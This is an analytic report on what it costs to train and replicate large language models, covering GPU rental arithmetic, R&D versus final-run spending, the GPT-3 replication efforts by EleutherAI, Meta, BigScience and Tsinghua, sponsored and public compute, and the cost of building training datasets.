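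Suppose a company spends $50 million training a model and leaves the weights on a badly guarded server. A thief would have to pay only for breaking in and running the model, and spending ten times as much on training would not make the server harder to break into. Rethink Priorities estimated that someone with the weights of BLOOM, an open-weight model about the size of GPT-3, could generate 150 million words in a day for about $240 in computing costs.

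A higher training cost might make a stolen model harder to use, if the extra money went into a bigger network. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 linked AI chips. Anyone may download Kimi K3, but Commey observes that people without such hardware are still far from being able to use it.

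## What a training run costs, and who has to pay it

How long cost remains a barrier depends on how much someone would have to spend to copy the result. Published cost figures for a model can differ a thousandfold, mostly because they include different expenses.

### Four separate bills

A company that develops a language model pays for four things that people often confuse:

- The final training run is the one that produces the released model. Its cost is the use of the chips for the weeks or months it lasts.
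- Research compute includes the final run, but also small experiments, failed runs, models the company never releases, and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by other models).
- Hardware means the chips, the servers that hold them, the network between them and the building. It lasts for years and serves many training runs.
- Salaries go to the people who design, run and repair all this.

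*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Other server parts made up 15 to 22 percent of the cost, the network 9 to 13 percent and energy only 2 to 6 percent. The chip figure is much lower than the purchase price because Epoch AI, the research institute behind the estimates, counts only the value the hardware loses during the run. If chips are useful for four years and a run occupies them for three months, roughly a sixteenth of their price counts toward the run.

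Buying the buildings and chips outright is far more expensive than renting them for a training run. A data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Few developers pay that themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which pay for the buildings and chips and recover the money through hourly charges.

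In the first half of 2025, Z.ai, a Chinese developer of language models, spent $183 million on research compute, $72 million on staff, $9 million on running its models for customers and $48 million on everything else, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of its accounts. Its revenue was $27 million, so investors had to cover most of the cost.

### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a simple formula to turn an amount of arithmetic into a rental bill:

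cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

A chip's peak speed is the most operations it can perform per second. For an H100, that is 989 trillion in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Utilisation is the share of peak speed the chip achieves in practice, which is below 100% because the chip spends some of its time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Multiplying by 3,600 converts operations per second to operations per hour.

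GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. Suppose a team retrained it on H100s at 40 percent utilisation, paying $2.74 an hour:

3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 3,600) ≈ 220,000 GPU-hours

220,000 × $2.74 ≈ $600,000

A thousand H100s could finish the job in about nine days. The hourly price comes from an index of completed rentals in mid-October, reported in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was $3.53 an hour, which would raise the bill to about $780,000.

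Utilisation matters as much. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for pretraining, on a slightly inferior chip that costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With those ranges, GPT-3 would cost between about $380,000 and $1.8 million to train. They assume even lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, because the model spends much of that stage generating attempts, which keeps the chips less busy than training does. Their main text gives 5 to 20 percent and their appendix 1 to 10 percent, so a dollar figure for a model with a lot of reinforcement learning is much less certain than one for GPT-3.

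### How much of the research budget the final run takes

Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with roughly a tenth going to the final runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. In January 2026, the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong, and their filings included their spending on research compute. Both had published most of their models, so Denain and Wu could estimate what the final runs had cost and compare that with each company's total spending on research compute.

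The analysis compared each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later, because a company pays for a model's compute months before releasing it. MiniMax's spending from October 2024 to September 2025 was matched with its 2025 releases, and Z.ai's spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with its releases from October 2024 to September 2025. The analysis used the formula above with each model's FLOP count from Epoch AI's database, or an estimated range where the developer had disclosed too little. It repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different values for utilisation, price and any missing FLOP counts to test how much these uncertain inputs affected the result.

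| Company | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

Final runs accounted for less than half of spending at all three companies, although OpenAI spent more than twenty times as much as either of the others. The exact shares are less certain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2 percent, but this is too low because Denain and Wu could not remove the research behind those models from the total. Z.ai's figure covers only the computing it bought from other companies, not the hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower than 12.3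 percent.

The shares also measure spending rather than computation. Experiments waste more of a chip's time than final runs, because researchers wait between runs, debug programs and restart failed jobs. Final runs therefore probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

### What a follower can skip

Most of the remaining research compute goes to finding out what works. Researchers propose ideas and use the compute to test them, as Tadepalli (2026) explains in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. He uses a model in which the rate of progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, a laboratory with the same staff and a tenth of the compute would progress at about 35 percent of the speed. The exponents are assumed, but they reflect the reasonable idea that clever people can only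 partly make up for experiments they lack the compute to run.

A published finding gives a laboratory that is following others the result of an experiment somebody else paid for. Denain and Wu list several ways a follower can learn from a leader's work. It can read papers and hear rumours, study how a leading model behaves to work out how its developer built it, or train on that model's outputs. It may also just learn that something is possible and stop spending on alternatives.

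If followers save this way, companies behind the frontier should devote a larger share of their research compute to final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The test is also indirect, because Z.ai wants to sell something better than a copy and may spend whatever it saves on its own experiments. Its accounts show what it costs to compete with OpenAI, which could be far more than it costs to reproduce one of OpenAI's older models.

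Suppose a developer spends $500 million on research compute for a model, including $50 million for the final run. If it publishes nothing, a follower might have to repeat most of the $500 million. If it publishes a complete recipe and withholds only the weights, the follower needs about $50 million. If costs fall 2.5-fold a year, the delay formula from the previous section gives 4.3 years instead of 6.8 for a group with $1 million. Publishing the recipe therefore shortens the public's protection by two and a half years, even though the weights are withheld.

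Real followers fall between these cases, since even a published method may take several expensive attempts to get right, as Leahy's did. Some of the developer's experiments would have been for other products. But a developer that publishes its methods in detail should count only the cost of retraining as a barrier, whatever it spent on discovering them. For example, a small model may be trivial to copy even if finding it took thousands of trials and a great deal of money.

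### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known figure for the cost of a training run comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released DeepSeek-V3 and its weights in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a total of 2.788 million GPU-hours and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total cost of $5.576 million. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, training the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took only 5,000.

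The total is plausible. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb of six operations per token for each parameter in use gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times GPT-3's total. Doing that in 2.664 million chip-hours would require each chip to sustain about 35 percent of its 16-bit peak, which is at the top of Denain and Wu's range. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, for which the chip has a higher peak, so it did not need unusually good utilisation.

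DeepSeek stated that the $5.6 million figure leaves out its earlier research and its experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out salaries and the purchase of the cluster, which had 2,048 H800 chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips alone would have cost about $61 million, and the run used them for eight weeks. Many commentators in early 2025 nevertheless compared this figure for a single training run with the entire budgets of American laboratories.

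The $5.6 million figure is still close to the right one for judging the cost barrier, because a skilled team that already had the data would pay roughly that much to train the model again from DeepSeek's description.

### What frontier runs cost in 2026

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found that the cost of the most expensive runs, counting hardware and energy, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart built on Epoch AI's database, puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. That is roughly ten times GPT-4's cost in 2023, or about a doubling each year. Outsiders have to guess much of the underlying data, because the leading American companies stopped publishing the size of their models and training sets.

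Anthropic has since given a better figure for its own models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took at most 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, relays a clarification that this limit includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there points out that because the claim covers only "most" models, Anthropic's strongest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

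The table converts these quantities into dollars, using 40 percent utilisation and $2.74 an hour throughout. The last two columns show how many H100s would finish the run in 90 days and what they would cost to buy at an assumed $30,000 each.

| Model | GPU-hours | Rental cost | Chips for a 90-day run | Purchase of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP) | 220,000 | $600,000 | about 100 | $3 million |
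| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 2.3 million | $6.3 million | about 1,100 | $32 million |
| A run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 70 million | $190 million | about 32,500 | $1 billion |

The $190 million estimate could be too low for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning. If half of the 10²⁶ operations went to that stage, and the chips reached only 10 percent utilisation during it, the cost would rise to about $480 million. But many of the Claude models used considerably fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A final run for a leading public model in 2026 therefore probably costs between several tens of millions and several hundred million dollars, and the most powerful models may cost more.

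A single training run is a small part of what the companies spend. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development (Downing 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, up from $433 million in all of 2023 (You 2026, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*). A $190 million run would be about 2 percent of that quarter's bill. So a company's spending tens of billions of dollars a year on compute doesn't mean an outsider would need that much to copy one of its models.

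backslashN drew a worrying conclusion from the same disclosure. Some proposed international agreements would monitor large computing clusters and let research on algorithms continue in public, on the assumption that nobody could use the results without a cluster big enough to be noticed. If 10²⁶ FLOP or less is enough for a frontier model, that assumption is weaker than it looked.

### Having the money but not the chips

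A price per GPU-hour applies only to someone who can get the GPUs. A team training a frontier model needs tens of thousands of them at the same time, in one place or a few, connected by a fast network, and nobody can assemble such a cluster from hourly rental offers.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to invest nearly $700 billion that year. Rental prices had risen by about 30 percent by May. Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, Colossus 1, and part of another from its competitor xAI for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Colossus 1 has the computing power of about 300,000 H100s and could perform 10²⁶ operations in roughly ten days at 40 percent utilisation. According to TMTPost's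 report on the company's filing (2026), Anthropic's third-quarter bill also included $5 billion for short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than the same computing under multi-year contracts. Newcomers without a long contract would presumably pay the same premium and might also have to wait for capacity.

Despite the shortage, a well-funded company that was willing to pay extra could probably find the 32,500 chips in the table. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. On its central assumption, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation by then, so 32,500 chips would be 0.2 percent of the total.

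Export controls can stop buyers who could afford the chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, though it has changed the rules several times. NVIDIA designed the H800 to comply with the first version by slowing the connections between chips, and DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s. The controls also don't block all access to computing. In January 2025 the US government put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on its list of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Z.ai still spent $183 million on research compute in the next six months, and Denain and Wu think it got most of its core computing from outside providers.

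A team must also keep the chips running. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s, in which the job stopped 466 times, or about once every three hours. Most of the unplanned stops came from faulty hardware. Meta's engineers had built tools to find the broken part and restart quickly, and they kept the cluster training more than 90 percent of the time. A team without those tools might get half as much useful work done per hour and so pay twice as much, or might never finish.

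People who can do this are scarce, even for companies with plenty of chips. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was offering top researchers enormous pay packages that year and personally delivering soup to them.

A shortage of chips, or of people with experience running them, can exclude groups that could afford a training run. A state under export controls may have billions of dollars but too few chips, while a California start-up with $200 million from investors can sign a contract for the chips but may struggle to hire anyone who has run so many at once. Neither problem is serious for a model the size of GPT-3, which can be trained on about a hundred H100s in three months.

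## GPT-3-scale replications and the compute donated to them

Training a model like GPT-3 costs roughly $600,000 at 2026 compute rental prices, but it cost millions of dollars when OpenAI published its paper in May 2020. Over the next two years, a group of volunteers, a large company, an international research workshop and a Chinese university tried to build a comparable model, and only the company paid for its own computing.

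### Who built the models and who paid

The volunteers called themselves EleutherAI. They started the group on the chat service Discord in 2020, wanting an open version of GPT-3 but not expecting to get very far (EleutherAI, 2021). One member, Connor Leahy, still had free use of Google's TPUs from his attempt to replicate GPT-2. The group planned to get more chips by asking for them ("please, sir, may I have some more?"), according to an early EleutherAI FAQ.

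Google's free chips were enough to train two smaller models. EleutherAI's *GPT-Neo 2.7B* describes a model with 2.7 billion parameters, trained on 420 billion tokens. InfoQ (2021) reported that GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, took about five weeks to train on a group of TPUs and scored about as well as OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. In *Import AI 253*, Clark (2021) wondered who at Google was providing the compute and what they thought of the project.

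EleutherAI needed a larger donor to train a model on the scale of GPT-3, and in January 2021 the cloud company CoreWeave agreed to supply the GPUs. Instead of paying, EleutherAI would thank the company prominently, distil the model into something cheaper to run, and publish the weights. A worldwide chip shortage then delayed the hardware, and the model that EleutherAI released in February 2022 had 20 billion parameters instead of 175 billion. Black, Biderman and colleagues report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) that they trained it on 96 A100s, the generation of NVIDIA chip before the H100.

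Meta released OPT-175B three months later. In *OPT*, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) described replicating GPT-3 as their primary goal. BLOOM came from BigScience, a workshop of academic, industrial and independent researchers that Hugging Face started with two French public bodies. French research agencies gave BigScience an estimated $3.4 million worth of computing time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. Tsinghua University built GLM-130B on 96 eight-chip servers paid for by the start-up Zhipu, now Z.ai.

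| Model | Release | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 (paper) | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ | V100s | OpenAI, on a cluster from Microsoft |
| GPT-Neo | March 2021 | 2.7 billion | 6.8 × 10²¹ | TPUs | Google |
| GPT-J | June 2021 | 6 billion | 1.6 × 10²² | TPUs | Google |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | February 2022 | 20 billion | 5.7 × 10²² | 96 A100s | CoreWeave |
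| OPT-175B | May 2022 | 175 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ | 992 A100s | Meta |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10²³ | Jean Zay supercomputer | French research agencies |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | more than 10²³ | 768 A100s | Zhipu |

Most of the totals come from the rule of six operations per parameter per token, but GPT-J's comes from its reported speed and the length of the run. Lockwood's *OPT-175B* gives a higher figure for that model, 4.3 × 10²³ operations, which probably includes calculations repeated to save memory.

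Estimates of GPT-NeoX-20B's training compute also differ. Ben Cottier, who wrote Rethink Priorities' case studies of GPT-3 and similar models, estimated 9.3 × 10²² FLOP and described that as roughly three times GPT-3's compute, but by his own numbers it is about 0.3 times. The figure in the table is lower still, at less than a fifth of GPT-3's compute.

### What Meta's engineers had to know

Meta's team had money, the settings from the GPT-3 paper and the public Megatron-LM code, but it still needed engineers on call throughout the training run. Meta published the engineers' 114-page logbook.

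Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months, according to Zhang and colleagues. Each time, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones, and resumed from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the training state. They cycled out more than 100 machines and estimated that the system restarted automatically at least 70 more times. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports more than 40 interruptions in one two-week period, based on Meta's records.

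The loss also sometimes diverged, rising instead of falling, even when the hardware was working. The engineers learned to go back to an earlier checkpoint and continue with a lower learning rate. They chose the checkpoint by watching two quantities. When the loss diverged, the multiplier that keeps very small numbers from being rounded to zero tended to collapse, and the size of the signals in the network's last layer tended to spike. The engineers also lowered the cap on the size of each update, and tried a simpler procedure for updating the weights, which they abandoned when progress stalled.

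Zhang and colleagues noted that papers generally leave out details like these, probably because developers can't test mid-run changes one at a time without paying for much more compute. So even Meta could not be sure which of its interventions had been necessary. A team repeating the work with the same code and logbook would still have to judge when to intervene in its own run.

Interruptions also lengthened the run. At the speed Meta reported, the computation would have taken about 33 days, but the run lasted 56 to 63 days. Lockwood calculates that the cluster did useful training only 52 to 59 percent of the time. Meta later kept its much larger Llama 3 cluster training more than 90 percent of the time, which gives some idea of how much a team can gain from practice.

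EleutherAI later recounted that its members spent two weeks getting an unfamiliar type of network to work well. The run also crashed more than once because they forgot to move checkpoints off a disk before it filled up. Testing settings at full size would have taken too much compute, so they chose a learning rate between those that OpenAI had published for models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. They also found a coding mistake in the network's layers too late to start again, although small experiments suggested that it did no harm.

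Stella Biderman, one of the project's leaders, told Cottier that the group's experience with smaller models had helped a lot, and that it had "probably got a bit lucky". Still, a project may need only a few experts. Dozens of people worked on BLOOM's design, but Stas Bekman of Hugging Face thought its engineering group probably had three people.

### Cottier's case studies

Cottier spent about 500 hours studying how models like GPT-3 spread. He used public documents and interviewed or wrote to about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text from left to right, used all its parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Seven of his nine cases qualified. He counted a model as a replication if it had the same architecture as the original, started from random weights and scored within 2 percent of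 the original on the same tests.

DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months. It finished training Gopher in December 2020 but did not make the weights widely available. The first open equivalent, OPT-175B, took 23 months. It scored about 2 percent below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, so it only just met Cottier's standard.

OPT-175B was only partly open, since researchers had to apply to Meta for its weights. Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands could get access. Anyone could download BLOOM from July 2022, but it may have been somewhat weaker. *GLM-130B* (2022) reports that its model clearly outperformed GPT-3 on many English tests and that neither OPT-175B nor BLOOM showed the same advantage. In November 2022, 30 months after OpenAI's paper, Cottier was still 90 percent confident that nobody could immediately download a model indisputably better than GPT-3.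 So DeepMind lacked a model comparable to GPT-3 for seven months, academics for about two years, and people unwilling to apply to Meta for perhaps longer.

Cottier also compared what GPT-3 and OPT-175B took to build. The ranges are his 90 percent intervals.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| All compute, including experiments and failures | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
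| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

Better chips explain most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. The A100s Meta used have about two and a half times the peak speed of the V100s OpenAI used and more than twice the memory, so the model fits on fewer chips. Meta also seems to have kept its chips busier.

The totals in the second row are less reliable. Cottier assumed that a project's total compute spending is about three times the cost of its final run, with a range of two to five times, so his figures don't measure how much experimentation a follower avoids. Zhang and colleagues estimated that OPT-175B's total carbon emissions, including experiments and downtime, were about twice those of the final run. If the dollar cost also doubled, Meta's compute would have cost about $3.4 million in total.

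Cottier concluded that lack of access to compute did the most to slow copying, followed by lack of expertise. He estimated that compute cost a typical project 16 times as much as salaries, with an interval of 3 to 81, but warned that salaries understate the scarcity of experts because new ones take years to train. He thought data and ideas had been minor obstacles by comparison.

Cottier listed three things that sped up copying, in order of importance: publicity about what GPT-3 could do, sponsored compute, and free software for training large models. Publicity grew most when people began posting examples from OpenAI's paid service, some time after the paper came out. He thought GPT-3 also led Google and DeepMind to do similar work sooner.

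His estimates support the idea that code is a small obstacle for a capable team. He thought the lack of public training code delayed GPT-NeoX-20B by about two months and OPT-175B by about two weeks. He also estimated that knowing all of OpenAI's settings would save a follower about 8 percent of the compute. OPT-175B, GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM all used parts of Megatron-LM, so several of the groups that could get enough chips started from the same free software.

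Cottier had medium to high confidence in his account of past events, but only low to medium confidence in his predictions. His cases all came from one family of models, and many of his estimates span a factor of ten. He was 85 percent confident that every publicly known GPT-3-like model of the first two years came from an AI company with more than $10 million or from a partnership that included one. His data would not have included a secret government model, and he excluded leaks and espionage. His ranking therefore applies to organisations that train models and announce them, while a cautious developer may be worried about others.

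### Whether EleutherAI could have matched GPT-3

Cottier treats GPT-NeoX-20B as a failed attempt to replicate GPT-3, but EleutherAI's members thought they had come closer than that suggests. By mid-2021 the group had code that could scale to 175 billion parameters and was waiting for chips. Sid Black, the model's lead developer, told Cottier that they "probably could have" replicated GPT-3 if CoreWeave had offered more chips. After reading Cottier's doubts, Black put the chance at 40 to 50 percent.

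The group also lost interest in going further. EleutherAI recalled that its leaders began leaving for other jobs after the release, and that it was hard to keep volunteers whose new skills were worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. By the end of 2022, other organisations had published models as large as GPT-3. EleutherAI had wanted such models mainly to study them, so it stopped trying to build bigger ones and did the research instead. This explains why it never went back to the 175-billion-parameter model, but not why it had only a 20-billion-parameter one in February 2022, before anyone else had published a replacement for GPT-3. The chip shortage seems a better explanation for that.

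EleutherAI may have been closer to GPT-3 in compute than the size of its model suggests. In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws, which showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Using those laws, Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on 1.17 trillion tokens, would match GPT-3's predicted loss, though not necessarily its score on every task. Training it would take about 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, and EleutherAI had just used between half and nine-tenths of that amount. EleutherAI would have needed about four times as much text as it had collected, but not hundreds of extra chips, so part of what the volunteers lacked was knowledge of how best to use the chips they had been given.

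### When a sponsor pays

The case for withholding expensive models assumes that the people who would misuse them can't pay to train their own. EleutherAI couldn't pay either, but it trained GPT-NeoX-20B and, according to Black, spent none of its own money on compute. A group without the money can therefore copy a model if a sponsor agrees to provide the compute, and the sponsor may have its own reasons for agreeing.

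CoreWeave's reasons were commercial. It was setting up a cloud business and wanted experienced people to test its hardware and find out what customers training large models would need. In its announcement of the finished model, CoreWeave (2022) also advertised GooseAI, a new paid service that made the model available to businesses the same day. Google lent its TPUs partly to get researchers to try them. A gang planning a phishing campaign would have much less to offer a sponsor and would have to hide what the model was for, so sponsorship probably doesn't help many criminals train their own models.

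Criminals don't need their own sponsor to use a large model if a sponsored developer publishes its weights, as CoreWeave's deal with EleutherAI required. Published weights can be run cheaply. EleutherAI's model ran on two high-end gaming graphics cards, and Tsinghua's researchers compressed theirs to run on four.

The relevant budget in the delay formula may therefore be the largest donation anyone will make towards an open model, rather than what the misuser can spend. In the earlier example, a group with $1 million had to wait 4.3 years to copy a $50 million model. A foundation willing to give $10 million would wait only 1.8 years, and the group could then download the resulting model.

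Sponsors and developers can limit the spread of replicated models by attaching conditions. Meta, which trained OPT-175B at its own expense, gave the full-size model only to approved researchers, under a non-commercial licence. CoreWeave could have asked for the same terms in return for the compute it donated. Anyone who wants to slow a model's spread has a reason to talk to the organisations with spare chips, because there are far fewer of them than people who might download the model.

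EleutherAI would have objected to such conditions. Black and colleagues argued that keeping weights private does not prevent misuse and mostly hinders researchers outside a few large organisations. They thought the companies and governments able to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than "a random individual". If so, a cost barrier excludes the less dangerous people. But they gave little evidence for this comparison, and a release can add new misusers without making companies or governments any safer. They also said their argument depended on the circumstances of this particular release, so it doesn't necessarily apply to a much stronger model.

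### Public and pooled computing since 2025

The French grant for BLOOM was large for its time, but public institutions have since paid for much bigger runs. In September 2025 two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, an open 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. That comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twenty times GPT-3's total and nearly twice DeepSeek-V3's. At the H100 price used in the previous section, the run would cost about $12 million. Two months later the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters and was trained on nearly 6 trillion tokens. Training that version took three to four times as much compute as GPT-3.

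Neither institution was close to the frontier. The $190 million run of 10²⁶ FLOP in the previous section would take about sixteen times as much compute as Apertus did. A government could afford such a run, but it would be a far larger commitment than any of the gifts described here.

Large models are also awkward to train on public machines. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of models from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, estimated that the 40-billion-parameter version would take about 215 days to train. The cluster was new, so faulty GPUs were more likely, and once it opened to other users, each new job had to wait in a queue. The *LLM360 K2* (2025) team, which trained an open 65-billion-parameter model, had hardware problems almost every week on just 480 GPUs. One failed GPU stopped the entire job, so the team kept four spare servers.

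In August 2026 Argonne National Laboratory (2026), which runs public supercomputers, offered a course on coping with these problems. It was for researchers who know supercomputers but may be new to training language models, and it covered failures, checkpoints and automatic restarts, using lessons from the laboratory's own runs. A course can't replace months of experience, but it should ease Cottier's second obstacle, the shortage of expertise, for the next publicly funded team.

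Developers can also pool machines that belong to different owners. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens using computers on three continents. Ordinary internet connections are much slower than the network inside a data centre, so each site trained its own copy for a while before combining its updates with the others. The run took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, roughly as much as GPT-NeoX-20B and a fifth of GPT-3's total. A pooled project can carry on if it loses one contributor, whereas EleutherAI had to wait for chips from a single company that could have refused to supply them.

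## What it costs to build a training dataset

The compute costs in the previous sections assume that a team already has its training data. For some models the data are free, and for others they cost far more than the chips. It depends on which kind of data the model needs:

- Filtered web text is ordinary writing from the internet with the junk removed. Developers use it for pretraining, and most of the cost is computing time.
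- Human-written or human-graded examples show a model how to respond. A lawyer might write a good answer to a legal question, or rank several answers from a model. Most of the cost is wages.
- Task environments are practice settings for reinforcement learning. Each contains software for the model to use, an instruction, and an automatic check on the result. Most of the cost is the time of engineers and experts.

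### Web text

Most large web datasets start from Common Crawl, a small non-profit that has saved copies of web pages since 2008 and gives them away. Its archive exceeds 9.5 petabytes, according to the Mozilla Foundation (2024). *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens, over three hundred times as many as GPT-3 trained on.

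Most of these pages are useless for training. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion documents and kept 15 percent of them. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the largest cut was of very short and very long documents, which made up 40 percent of the total. Other filters removed pages with too few letters or too much repetition, non-English pages, and stray phrases such as "items in cart". The servers for this step cost about $11,300.

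That figure leaves out staff and deduplication, the removal of documents that are nearly the same. Deduplication can take more processor time than filtering. The German-led project OpenGPT-X used about 46,000 processor-hours to filter its web text and 221,000 to deduplicate it, according to *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (2024). If the same ratio held for Olmo 3, deduplication would have added about $55,000.

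In his case studies for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that producing the raw web text dataset for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost about $660,000, with a 90 percent interval of $270,000 to $1.3 million. He put total compute costs at 31 times that, with an interval of 7 to 97. His figure of $49 million for GPT-3's total compute would make the ratio about 74, so the 31 presumably describes a typical project. At either ratio, the cost of the text would not have stopped a team that could afford the compute.

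Followers could soon use a published dataset instead of paying to build their own. EleutherAI needed a dataset for its models, so it built and published *The Pile* (2021), 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, including books, papers and code. Cottier guessed that the lack of a ready-made dataset had delayed EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B by about four weeks. Meta then used part of the Pile to train OPT-175B.

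Later datasets needed less assembly by hand. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reported that models trained only on filtered web text outperformed models trained on the Pile with the same compute. The Falcon team published 600 billion tokens of this filtered text, twice the amount GPT-3 trained on.

The filtering recipes are public too. Olmo 3's filters use a list of banned web addresses from FineWeb, a dataset that Hugging Face published in 2024, and most of their other rules come from a project called DCLM. DCLM's unfiltered pool contains 240 trillion tokens, about sixteen times as many as DeepSeek-V3 trained on. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) used about 500 billion tokens from a free, cleaned version of DCLM, and the contract for the compute was $476,000.

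The leading companies may have better filters, which they keep to themselves. One experiment suggests that a follower could partly make up for weaker filters with more compute. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on a small pool of raw web text with models trained on five filtered versions of it. Filtering helped at first, but models with at least 330 million parameters did better with the raw text after training on it many times. The pools held at most 10 billion tokens, so the result may not hold for a frontier model.

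### Text that belongs to someone

Web text is cheap partly because developers rarely pay the people who wrote it. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models from scratch. The estimates are deliberately low. They assume that writers produce 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries, which comes to about $2 per thousand words. At this rate, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, whereas its fifteenth edition cost $32 million.

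Even so, the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as the training run for every model studied. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. For three of the ten companies examined, the text would have cost more than a year's revenue.

A copier doesn't have to pay any of this, because the text already exists. The estimate would matter if the law made developers pay. Kandpal and Raffel think developers should pay, but they acknowledge the objection that only the richest companies could then afford to train large models. They also describe the argument that a model learns from text much as a person does, and that a programmer who gets a raise after reading a helpful blog post doesn't owe the writer anything. American courts have not yet settled when training on copyrighted text is lawful.

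Training data is already getting harder to obtain for developers who follow the rules. The Pile has gone offline. Reddit, whose links the Brown students used to rebuild WebText, now has a licensing deal with OpenAI. Many website owners ask AI companies not to crawl their sites, though there is evidence that some companies do so anyway.

Universities and open-source groups are probably the most exposed to copyright claims. If they publish their data, copyright owners can see what they used, while most companies disclose only how much text they trained on. Criminals have little reason to care about copyright, but it can still slow misuse indirectly, because many people who misuse models depend on law-abiding groups to train them and publish the weights.

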